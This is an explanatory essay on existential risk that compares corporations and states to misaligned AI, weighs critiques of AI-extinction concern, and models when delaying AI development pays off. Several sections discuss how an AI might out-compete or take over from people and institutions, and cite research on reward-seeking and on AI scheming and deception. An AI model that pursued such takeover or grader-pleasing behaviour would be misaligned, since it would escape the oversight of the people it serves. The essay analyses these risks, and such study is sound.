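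Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg made a related argument in 2014 about the "Anthropocene", a proposed name for the period in which humans have transformed the planet. They objected to attributing this transformation to the human species as a whole. A small number of British factory owners took up steam power, and most people then alive had no part in the decision. Malm and Hornborg argued that something only some humans did cannot be explained by human nature alone.

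The usual reply is that powerful institutions serve mass demand. Oil companies sell to billions of people, and customers release most of the carbon when they burn the fuel. Bostrom points out that warming would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive cars chose to. The figure for past emissions also looks less striking given that the United States, the European Union and China together have about 2.2 billion inhabitants, more than a quarter of humanity.

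Nuclear weapons have public support as well. Thompson, who spent years campaigning against them, warned that phrases such as "the military-industrial complex" make the problem sound confined to one part of society. Weapons programmes employ civil servants, scientists and academics, and trade unions defend the jobs. He wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union did not *have* such complexes but *were* them, and that exterminism was "a human issue", not a class issue.

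But people can only support what they know about. Thompson also described governments using secrecy and propaganda to win the public's agreement. FJehn adds that fossil fuel companies knew about global warming for decades and paid for misinformation campaigns. A driver in 1985 who had never heard of climate change wanted transport and heating, and would presumably have chosen cleaner versions at the same price. Companies sell energy because many people want it, but that doesn't excuse them for hiding what their product does.

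The concentration view is most convincing about nuclear weapons, since two governments could remove most of the danger, and least convincing about the climate. It is also more compatible with the structural view than it seems. FJehn says that the institutions probably don't want to ruin the world, and take risks because they seek profit and face competitors. If so, replacing their leaders would not change much, because the next leaders would face the same competitors. But concentration does make an agreement easier to reach, since it requires bringing together two governments or five companies rather than eight billion people.

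### People who want to destroy the world

So far nobody in this account has wanted a catastrophe. Some people do. As FJehn describes it, the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a test in 2018 for finding them, which is to ask who would press a button that instantly killed everyone. Torres listed four kinds of people who might:

- believers in an apocalypse who want to hasten it, such as James Ellison, the leader of an American militia, who thought that a race war would bring about the return of Christ;
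- people who think that preventing suffering is all that matters, and that only an empty world has none;
- radical environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without humans, such as the Gaia Liberation Front;
- individuals with private motives, such as Eric Harris, one of the killers at Columbine High School, who wrote that he wanted to kill mankind.

(Torres added two possible agents that are not human, hostile aliens and a superintelligence with the wrong values.)

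Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that among eight billion people there are almost certainly some who would destroy humanity if they could. They still judge the chance of terrorists causing an existential catastrophe to be "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. A person acting alone is unlikely to have the means, and a group needs members who share the aim. Few ideologies lead to that aim, and many that seem to do so require survivors. For example, a group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with its own members.

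Researchers writing in 2023 knew of no group that had openly adopted the idea of ending all life to end suffering. In 2025 a bomber with similar beliefs attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn notes that people with such views seem to be using only conventional weapons for now.

Terrorists could also do harm indirectly. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe "spoilers", who would sabotage an effort to prevent a catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. Sabotage would take much less skill than killing everyone, but it would matter only if an asteroid were already heading for Earth.

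In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked whether the many weak actors or the few strong ones pose the greater danger of biological attack. According to FJehn, they model an attack as a series of steps, including having the idea, making it work, avoiding capture and reaching a global scale. Failure at any step ends the attempt, and actors with more resources are more likely to complete each one.

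Some invented numbers show why this favours the strong. Suppose there are five steps, and 1,000 small groups that want to attack, each with a 10 per cent chance of passing any one step. Suppose there is also one powerful institution with the same aim and an 80 per cent chance at each step. The expected numbers of successful attacks are

$$1000\times 0.1^5=0.01 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times 0.8^5\approx 0.33.$$

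The single institution is about 33 times as dangerous as all the small groups together. But if better technology raised the small groups' chance of success at each step from 10 to 20 per cent, their total would rise to 0.32 and the two dangers would be almost equal. Improvements that seem modest at each step multiply, so the model's reassuring result about small groups could quickly go out of date. The model also compares only actors who want to attack. Few governments do, and the most worrying exception would be one with a malevolent leader.

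### What each answer would change

If humanity is an immature agent, the remedy is for it to grow up. Ord wants it to set aside some of the benefits of technology to guard against the risks. Sandberg wants people to keep improving the institutions through which they reflect and coordinate. He doesn't think this requires a world government, since a person can be autonomous despite conflicting impulses. Neither proposal specifies who has to act first. Collins argues that a group which is not yet an agent cannot have a duty to become one, because only an agent could carry out that duty. The work therefore falls to particular governments, organisations and people.

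If the structure is to blame, governments need to change the incentives it gives them, through treaties with inspections and penalties. Thompson put his hopes in a peace movement that would span the two blocs and weaken both, though he thought it would probably fail. Bostrom sees little promise in stopping technology or changing human motives, and concludes that a general solution would need much stronger global governance and much more effective policing. If individuals could easily cause mass destruction, he thinks, only constant surveillance of everybody could prevent it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

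The threat from small groups calls for narrower measures. Bostrom mentions background checks in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. According to FJehn, Kallenborn and Ackerman also recommend making societies more resilient, which would help no matter who caused the disaster.

Those who blame a few institutions want to make them accountable, which conflicts with the remedy of a world authority that could watch everyone. Such an authority would be the kind of unchecked power that Kemp considers the source of the danger, and it would revive Caplan's worry about a tyranny that nobody could escape. FJehn prefers more democracy and less centralised decisions. But spreading power can also make things worse. In the example of the ten states, the problem is that each state bears only a tenth of the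 harm it causes, and with twenty states each would bear only a twentieth. Similarly, giving more countries nuclear weapons would spread power but make the world more dangerous.

It would be safer to keep the number of such actors small and let more people stop each one, as Arkhipov could aboard B-59. Congress could require a second person's consent for an American nuclear launch without waiting for a world government or for humanity to become wiser.

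## Why have corporations and states not ended the world, if misaligned agents are so dangerous?

The misaligned-agent argument seems to apply to companies and states as well as to AI, yet companies and states have existed for centuries without ending the world. Some people conclude that the argument must be wrong about AI, while others conclude that we should fear companies and states instead. The comparison behind both conclusions is older than modern AI.

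### Machines made of people

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, compared organizations to dangerous machines in the early 1950s in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He feared machines that carry out their instructions literally, and illustrated the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He thought government bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations were "machines of flesh and blood" and could be just as deadly, because they use people as cogs instead of as responsible human beings.

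The novelist Charles Stross gave the idea its best-known modern form in a talk to hackers in Leipzig in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips. Whatever a company makes, it also needs revenue, which Stross thinks is as vital to it as breathing is to a mammal. This is the corporate version of the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. His main example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. Stross treats the deaths of about one and a quarter million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of the drive to sell cars.

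That is roughly one person in every 6,400 each year, which is dreadful but far from extinction. Stross accepted that safety laws have made cars much less deadly. He also saw little sign that human-like, self-directed AI was coming.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published a similar essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), in the same month. It begins with Elon Musk's story about an AI whose task is to pick strawberries, and which destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described Musk's own industry well. He argued that technology billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they behave that way themselves. They had created "a devil in their own image", he wrote, in a phrase quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017).

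The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted the comparison but rejected this use of it in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and future AI systems both optimise for something other than human welfare, and that either could know what people value without having any reason to act on it. Facebook's employees, for example, know that users enjoy seeing their friends in person. But he compared Chiang's reasoning to saying that stars are the real fusion power plants, so nobody will ever build one on Earth. Some readers replied that Chiang was criticising capitalism and hardly making a claim about AI. If so, his essay is consistent, but it gives no reason to worry less about AI.

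The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the comparison to make people worry more about AI. The NZ Herald quotes him asking readers to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising its profit, "and it has won". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't completely specify what they want, so the machine doesn't have to develop wishes of its own. The fossil fuel example is loose, since an industry is a collection of rival companies with no common board, and this one won partly by selling what billions of people wanted to buy. Still, it shows how a badly chosen objective can do great harm even when nobody involved is malicious.

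*The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023) explains why the people inside a company often don't step in when its objective starts to cause harm. Companies pay directors and senior managers partly in stock options, so the people who are supposed to correct the company's behaviour also profit from the share price it maximises. Purdue Pharma, for example, lobbied regulators to limit the warnings on its painkiller OxyContin and sold the drug as non-addictive.

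In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023), a professor of politics at Cambridge, extends the comparison to states. He describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people built for their own convenience. They are like machines in that the same design works almost anywhere, whoever staffs it. Denmark and South Korea, for example, share this design and little else, and both are rich. Some futurists expect AI to bring a "Singularity", a change so great that it transforms what it is to be human. Runciman calls the last two centuries of rising wealth and doubled life expectancy the First Singularity, and gives states and corporations much of the credit. He also thinks they have the power to kill everyone, and that if the world ends in war or environmental ruin, states and corporations, rather than "us", will have ended it.

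### Markets, bureaucracies and shoggoths

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a different conclusion from a similar starting point. Their essay for *The Economist*, *Behold the AI shoggoth*, argues that language models have much older cousins in markets and bureaucracies. The essay was a reply to a popular internet joke from 2023 that portrayed language models as shoggoths, shapeless monsters from a novel by H. P. Lovecraft. Lovecraft's shoggoths were slaves who rose against their creators, and the joke implies that AI may do the same, as Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) explains.

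Farrell and Shalizi set out the resemblance between markets, bureaucracies and large models at more length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. All these systems make a complicated world manageable by discarding most of the detail. The price of copper compresses what thousands of miners, builders and traders know into one number. A census similarly compresses information about a population, and a language model compresses a vast body of text. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they deny that markets and bureaucracies have intentions either.

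If they are right, the misaligned-agent argument fails early, at the step where AI systems become agents. But their account fits some systems much better than others. A model that answers a single question may well resemble a library. A system that works towards a goal for days, choosing its steps and revising its plans when they fail, meets List and Pettit's three conditions for agency, just as a company does. If Russell is right, such a system isn't safe merely because people gave it its goal.

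### Grace's test

Katja Grace tested the usual case for existential risk from AI by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" and asking whether anyone would accept the resulting argument.

| Premise about AI systems | Premise about corporations | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| They will probably pursue goals, because that makes them useful | They pursue goals, because that makes them profitable | Yes |
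| Training may produce goal-directed systems by accident | Nobody makes a corporation by machine learning | No |
| It is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and disastrous in the end | "Maximise revenue" is such a goal | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals they should have | The same is true | Mostly, though owners can replace managers and change their pay |
| They may take control quickly, by inventing powerful technology or improving themselves | No corporation has done this | No |
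| Otherwise they will take control slowly, because greater intelligence brings wealth and power | Large corporations have more wealth and power than almost any individual | Partly |

The last column is stricter than Grace, who writes only that a couple of pieces of the argument don't carry over to corporations and that they don't seem essential. Applied to corporations, the argument would imply that they are likely to make the future about as bad as an empty universe. Hardly anybody believes this. Corporations cause real problems, but people and other organised groups have mostly kept those problems under control, and corporate goals overlap with human ones enough for many people to be glad that corporations exist.

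This objection is that the argument proves too much. An argument must be faulty if the same reasoning leads to a conclusion known to be false. Grace expects defenders to reply that corporations are made of humans who can rein them in, or that they are not smart enough, or not coherent enough. Any of these replies may be correct. But the usual argument doesn't include them, and if they explain why corporations are safe, they have to be added as premises. A defender then has to show that AI systems will be smarter, more coherent or harder to rein in than corporations are.

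### Whether the conclusion is known to be false

The objection works only if corporations really are not an existential danger. In 1844 Britain made it easy to register a company, and the world has survived the 182 years since. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied natural extinction, they ruled out a level of risk if it gave humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving as long as it has. By that standard, 182 years of survival rules out only a risk above about 1 in 79 a year.

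The number of companies is better evidence. The misaligned-agent argument is about what almost any sufficiently capable agent with the wrong goals would do, yet millions of companies have existed, many of them large and ruthless, and none has come near to ruling the world. The East India Company probably came closest to fitting the argument. At its height it had a private army of about 260,000 men and governed much of India, until the British government took over its territories in 1858.

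Grace's test covers only corporations, and it is much less reassuring when applied to states. States pursue goals, often at the expense of foreigners, and the leading ones have nuclear weapons. If the world was lucky that Vasili Arkhipov was aboard B-59, its survival since 1945 doesn't prove that states are safe. Nobody knows whether misaligned states will bring about a catastrophe, so the objection applies mainly to companies.

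### Why a company is not a genius

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the fullest version of the reply that corporations are not smart enough. A company is superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But companies have no such advantage at work that one person has to do alone. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go than to choose its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

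Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. One chess game is weak evidence for this, particularly as the crowd played much better than most of its members could have alone. Pooling ideas evidently helps with strategy too, and the argument depends on how much it helps.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model to find out. Suppose that the quality of one person's ideas varies around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and that a team of $n$ people each suggest one idea and then use the best. The average quality of the team's choice is

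$$100+20\,c_n,$$

where $c_n$ is how many standard deviations above average the best of $n$ ideas tends to be.

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

Going from one person to ten adds 31 points, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 15. (Miles's own simulation gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but the gains shrink in the same way.) A thousand people are still much better than one, but they never have an idea that no human could have had.

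Miles thinks even this is too generous to companies. Colleagues tend to think alike, so their ideas vary less than the model assumes. Someone also has to recognise the best idea, which can be as hard as having it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but that move largely won the game. If a company had been playing and an employee had suggested the move, the managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

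### Speed, copying and coherence

A company can do more work in a day than any person, but it can't think any single thought faster. Miles compares this to posting a disk, which can deliver far more data than a slow internet connection but takes days to deliver the first piece. Extra staff don't help with tasks that can't be split up because each step depends on the one before. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of what makes companies controllable, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. Software could both do more work than a person and think each thought faster.

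A company also can't copy its best people. To get another brilliant engineer, it has to find one, and the two engineers then have to explain things to each other in words. An AI developer with enough computers can run ten thousand copies of the same system. In Miles's model, this differs from hiring more people because it raises the average quality of the team's ideas. If a company could fill every post with copies of someone whose ideas averaged 150, a single copy would match the best of a hundred ordinary employees. Adding more copies would then help less than the table suggests, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. The argument on Arbital also assumes that copies would cooperate perfectly.

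Finally, companies pursue their goals half-heartedly. Executives may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, or let a rival get ahead because they are lazy. Even if a company gained by having a rival's chief executive murdered, Arbital notes, the people who took the risk wouldn't receive all the benefit. Tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but their employees would still object to a plan that would kill them too. O'Reilly's point about pay is limited for the same reason, since stock options can persuade managers to harm customers or the climate, but managers couldn't benefit from the options if the plan killed them.

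It is uncertain whether AI systems will be more single-minded than corporations and states, so a defender of the AI argument can't simply assume it. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. People who buy AI systems may have the same preference, which would give developers good commercial reasons not to build relentless ones.

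### What a company cannot do without

List suggests that organisations and other group agents are a special case of AI, running on social instead of electronic hardware. A group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose three directors have agreed to launch a drug if demand is strong, the drug is safe and the company can afford it. They settle each question by majority vote.

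| | Strong demand? | Safe? | Affordable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company can go ahead with a launch that every director thinks is a mistake, even if none of them is greedy or dishonest. This is a small example of how an organisation's goals can differ from those of the people in it, which is the most worrying feature of the comparison with AI.

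But the board's decision still depends entirely on the directors. If one of them changed a single yes to a no, the launch would be cancelled. List notes that AI systems are somewhat different. People are the parts of a group agent, but they only cause an AI system to exist, much as parents have a child without being part of the adult it becomes. Once it is running, an AI system may need little or no human input, so List thinks it could become more autonomous than any group.

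A company's dependence on people is the best candidate for the premise that Grace asks for. A company can't survive if everyone who works for it leaves, and it can't carry out a plan that they all refuse to work on. Being made of people also explains most of the other differences, such as why a company thinks at human speed, can't duplicate talent and wavers in pursuit of its goals. An AI system wouldn't automatically have these limits, although it might have others.

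### Which differences exist in 2026

AI agents can already work quickly and in many copies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but no company could have hired 10,000 mathematicians, explained the problem to them and had an answer in under four days.

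The result also counts against the idea that large numbers help only with routine work, because finding a proof like this takes original ideas. How many of those ideas came from the agents is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. A computer can also check whether a proof is correct, so in Miles's terms, the agents didn't need a manager able to recognise a good answer. Most strategic decisions can't be checked this way, such as whether a company should enter a new market or a general should attack.

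AI systems are less impressive where somebody has to judge the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Miles finds this last fault in corporate managers, and running ten thousand copies of a system that has it won't help, because every copy will miss the same better ideas.

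There is less evidence about single-mindedness. Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of an OpenAI model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. Training can apparently make a system pursue approval more consistently, which is a step toward the single-mindedness warned about on Arbital but still far from a plan to take over the world.

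AI systems in 2026 therefore have two of the advantages that companies lack, and only partly have the others. Arbital also describes a hypothetical AI that improves its own algorithms so fast that it far surpasses every rival, which no AI system has done.

### What is left of the objection

Arbital gives the name "precedented therefore harmless" to the fallacy of arguing that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations because corporations came first. By the same reasoning, people could handle a supernova because governments have kept hydrogen bombs under control and both release energy by fusing atoms. The difference in scale matters more than the shared mechanism.

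The charge is fair against anyone who thinks the safety record of companies simply carries over to AI. Arbital makes a related complaint about people who call corporations "the real danger" without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. That complaint applies to Chiang's essay, if the essay was about AI, but not to Stross, who gave reasons for thinking superintelligence was unlikely. Those reasons look weaker now than in 2017.

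The charge also doesn't refute Grace, who asked defenders of the argument to state the differences. Arbital's list states them, which improves the argument but also means it requires more of an AI. The original argument was that AI systems would be more capable than people and would therefore win. Since companies are already more capable than individuals at many things and have not won, an AI would have to be more capable than all the people, companies and states that might oppose it, or so much faster that they couldn't respond in time.

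How likely AI systems are to take over the world depends on quantities nobody knows. Grace suggests that AI systems that were collectively slightly more capable than the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't do it, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Grace also doubts that intelligence brings power as reliably as proponents of the argument assume. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and clever people do not run the world. This is useful evidence about differences between humans, but we can infer little from it about a system that can think many times faster than any human and run in thousands of copies.

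The objection is therefore a valid criticism of the short version of the argument and a reason not to treat its conclusion as certain. It doesn't show that AI is safe, because AI systems already partly lack the features that have kept companies relatively harmless.

Companies may be losing those features too. Miles assumed for simplicity that the companies in his comparison did not use AI, but the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for a company. O'Reilly expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that own them, and Runciman asks what would happen if states and corporations no longer needed the people who have always been part of them. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would make decisions faster, copy its best workers and have fewer employees to object, so the history of companies run by people would be a poor guide to its safety.

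## Does the human threat make worry about AI misplaced, or AI worth building sooner?

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from humanity's record of destructiveness. Some think governments should worry about nuclear war and pandemics instead, or about the people who use AI rather than the machines. Others think humanity is so likely to ruin itself that it should hurry to build an AI that could prevent this.

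### Whether AI distracts from other dangers

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the field's leading researchers and executives signed it. Critics replied that AI should not be grouped with those threats.

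Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They noted that the world was still in a pandemic and that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, whereas they thought runaway AI would first need a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Signatories who really expected existing systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone, they argued, should shut down their data centres at once.

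Later that year, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, added that governments can pass only so many laws in a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They argued that extinction by AI should be treated like an asteroid impact, which people spend little on preventing because it is improbable and other problems are pressing. They compared the opposite view to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. They accepted that some research on extinction was worthwhile, but thought that making it a global priority would draw effort away from surveillance, disinformation, job losses, climate change and nuclear war.

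The comparison with asteroids works only if AI is about as unlikely to destroy humanity as an asteroid is. Ord estimates that the risk from AI over the next hundred years is 100,000 times higher. Even the small risk from asteroids has justified some work, and astronomers have already found more than nine in ten of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide.

Pascal's wager is a fair comparison for Schell's claim that any fraction of an infinite loss is infinite. But the case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on infinities. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were far less worried than the experts, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. For a population of 8 billion, that is an expected loss of

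$$0.0038\times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000\approx 30 \text{ million lives},$$

without counting anyone not yet born. Someone can dispute the 0.38 per cent, but it is an ordinary probability attached to an ordinary number of deaths.

The contrast between "real" and "speculative" dangers also confuses mass death with extinction. Nuclear weapons exist, but extinction through nuclear war is as speculative as extinction through AI. So the contrast is a good reason to put nuclear war first only for someone who cares mainly about mass death.

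### Evidence on crowding out

Richards and colleagues say that attention to extinction may impair work on known harms, and that "the converse is not true". For example, they say a rule against releasing AI models openly, meant to keep dangerous systems under control, could make it harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with large companies. But they offer no data, and it is hard to see why the effect would run in only one direction, since time a regulator spends on biased hiring software is also time not spent on extinction.

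Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, who have to divide fixed amounts of time and money.

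Some measures reduce the risk from both humans and AI, so people can support them without first deciding which is the greater threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of extinction, wrote in Scientific American that he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than "AI doom", but that it was not absurd to think AI could kill everyone. He recommended cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, because these measures would help against either a human or an AI attacker. He also supported AI safety research as worthwhile even to people who doubt the extinction argument, because it reduces smaller and more certain harms.

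### What has changed since 2023

Several of the critics' premises were about what AI could do, and some have held up better than others. Richards and colleagues described models that were easily fooled, made things up and sometimes failed at basic logical inference. AI systems still make mistakes, but in 2026 they also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the economist Li Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra of a paper on AI policy. The view that dangerous AI requires an unforeseeable breakthrough is also much harder to defend now that AI systems do a good deal of AI research.

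*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project's forecasters that, at full speed, going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outclasses the top human experts at virtually everything would take 18 months. The estimate may be wrong, but it makes the critics' plan to watch for warning signs and intervene later look riskier, because governments often take longer than 18 months to pass a law.

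The company leaders have also changed their position somewhat. Gan cites a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities to gain a year or two for safety work. This is much less drastic than closing the data centres, but it partly answers the challenge to act as though the danger were real.

Of the argument's premises, AI's dependence on people has held up best. Richards and colleagues pointed out that people mine the metals, build the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables, so a superintelligence that killed them would destroy its own support. Robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and a fully automated economy would take many visible steps, each one a chance to intervene. This is a good reason to think that an AI could not benefit from killing everyone soon, but a weaker reason to think that people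 would stay in charge, because an AI that needed workers could keep them alive and rule them.

Their argument from biology has a similar weakness. They argued that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, noting that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, probably helped to cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere. Many of the animals that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants. But this also means that something can wipe out other species without intelligence or hostility, so the example gives little reason to feel safe from a powerful machine that is indifferent to people.

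### Whether only the users are dangerous

Lazar and colleagues also objected that the 2023 statement seemed to be about an AI acting on its own. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI could, and much earlier. In their reading of history, the greatest dangers of technology come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. They noted that the executives who signed the statement were especially well placed to do this, and had proposed regulations that would strengthen their own position.

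Critics who expect people to misuse AI before AI becomes dangerous on its own are probably right about the order. An AI that helps someone make a disease or plan a coup doesn't need to have its own goals or escape human control. The critics are also reasonable to suspect the motives of AI executives who warn about the technology, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

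AI could still be more than a tool, and its users may not be the only danger. Richards and colleagues use the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which is programmed to set off its bombs under certain conditions, to show that a machine doesn't have to be intelligent to be catastrophic. Once those conditions arise, nobody can stop the machine, including the people who built it. A tool becomes a danger in its own right when it keeps acting after its users would want it to stop.

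Systems that work for long periods without supervision make this more likely. One person would need more than seven working years to review what the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did, even spending only one minute on each hour of their work. A computer could check their proof, but a company that gives agents a week to reorganise its computer network has no such check and may be unable to undo some of the steps.

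Scientific American adds that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems capable of scheming and deception. A user's good intentions offer little protection if the system hides what it is doing.

Whether the danger comes only from users or also from AI itself affects which safeguards make sense. If only users were dangerous, it would be enough to keep powerful AI away from criminals, terrorists and would-be dictators, and to give it to responsible people under proper oversight. Such controls are worth having, but they don't stop a system from acting against a responsible owner. People who deploy a system they don't understand still deserve blame, just as an engineer does for a bridge that falls down, but blaming them doesn't make the system safe.

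### The case for rescue

Some people accept that AI may be dangerous in itself but still want it soon, because they think people are more dangerous without it. A capable AI whose goals matched ours could detect new diseases, help states avoid war and perhaps defend against weapons nobody has invented yet. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* concludes that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all".

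Whether the human threat is a reason to build AI sooner depends on how two kinds of risk compare, which Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. Nuclear war is the usual example, since it could break out in any year that countries keep large arsenals. A step risk comes from going through a transition, and people face it once, however long they wait beforehand. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk if the outcome is either a catastrophe or an AI that protects humanity from then on. Waiting lets state risk build up, but it also gives people time to make the step safer.

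In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. On Ord's estimates, the existing state risks total only about 0.003 per cent a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Even a 1,000-year delay would add only about 3 per cent from these state risks.

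The case for hurrying is stronger when it rests on the danger from other inventions. By Ord's estimates, dangers that don't exist yet, such as engineered pandemics, together pose nearly as much risk as AI. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help people manage these later dangers, so humanity would face one gamble instead of several. But hurrying to build it first would leave less time to make it safe. McAleese prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, including AI, while speeding up protective ones. That avoids the dilemma if governments can do it.

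### When waiting pays

The trade-off can be written as a condition. Let the background risk $r$ be the yearly chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe. Let $p(T)$ be the chance that an AI transition $T$ years from now causes one.

If people build the AI today, humanity comes through with probability $1-p(0)$. If they wait, it has to survive $T$ years of background risk, with probability $(1-r)^T$, and then survive the transition, with probability $1-p(T)$. Waiting improves the odds if

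$$(1-r)^T\times(1-p(T))>1-p(0),$$

which rearranges to

$$p(T)<1-\frac{1-p(0)}{(1-r)^T}.$$

Suppose that the AI risk today is Ord's 10 per cent and the wait is ten years. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the calculation is

$$1-\frac{0.9}{0.999^{10}}\approx 0.091,$$

so waiting pays if the AI risk falls below about 9.1 per cent. Other background risks give very different answers.

| Background risk per year | The same risk over a century | Waiting ten years pays if AI risk falls from 10% to below |
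|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.3% | 9.97% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 63% | 0.5% |

Ord's estimates for all the human-made dangers except AI add up to a little under 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, removing a tenth of the AI risk would be more than enough to justify a ten-year wait for safety research. At 1 per cent a year, the research would have to remove nearly all of the AI risk, and above about 1.05 per cent, the wait would not be worthwhile even if the research made AI perfectly safe. But a background risk of 1 per cent a year would mean a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe in a century, far above the typical estimate in any of the surveys, most of which also counted the risk from AI.

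Ten years is an arbitrary choice, though, and a shorter wait can make sense when a longer one does not. Suppose the AI risk shrinks steadily at a rate $k$, so that $p(t)=p(0)e^{-kt}$. A little more waiting removes AI risk at the rate $kp$. It costs $r(1-p)$, the chance that a background disaster destroys a future in which the AI would have worked out. The two are equal when

$$p=\frac{r}{r+k}.$$

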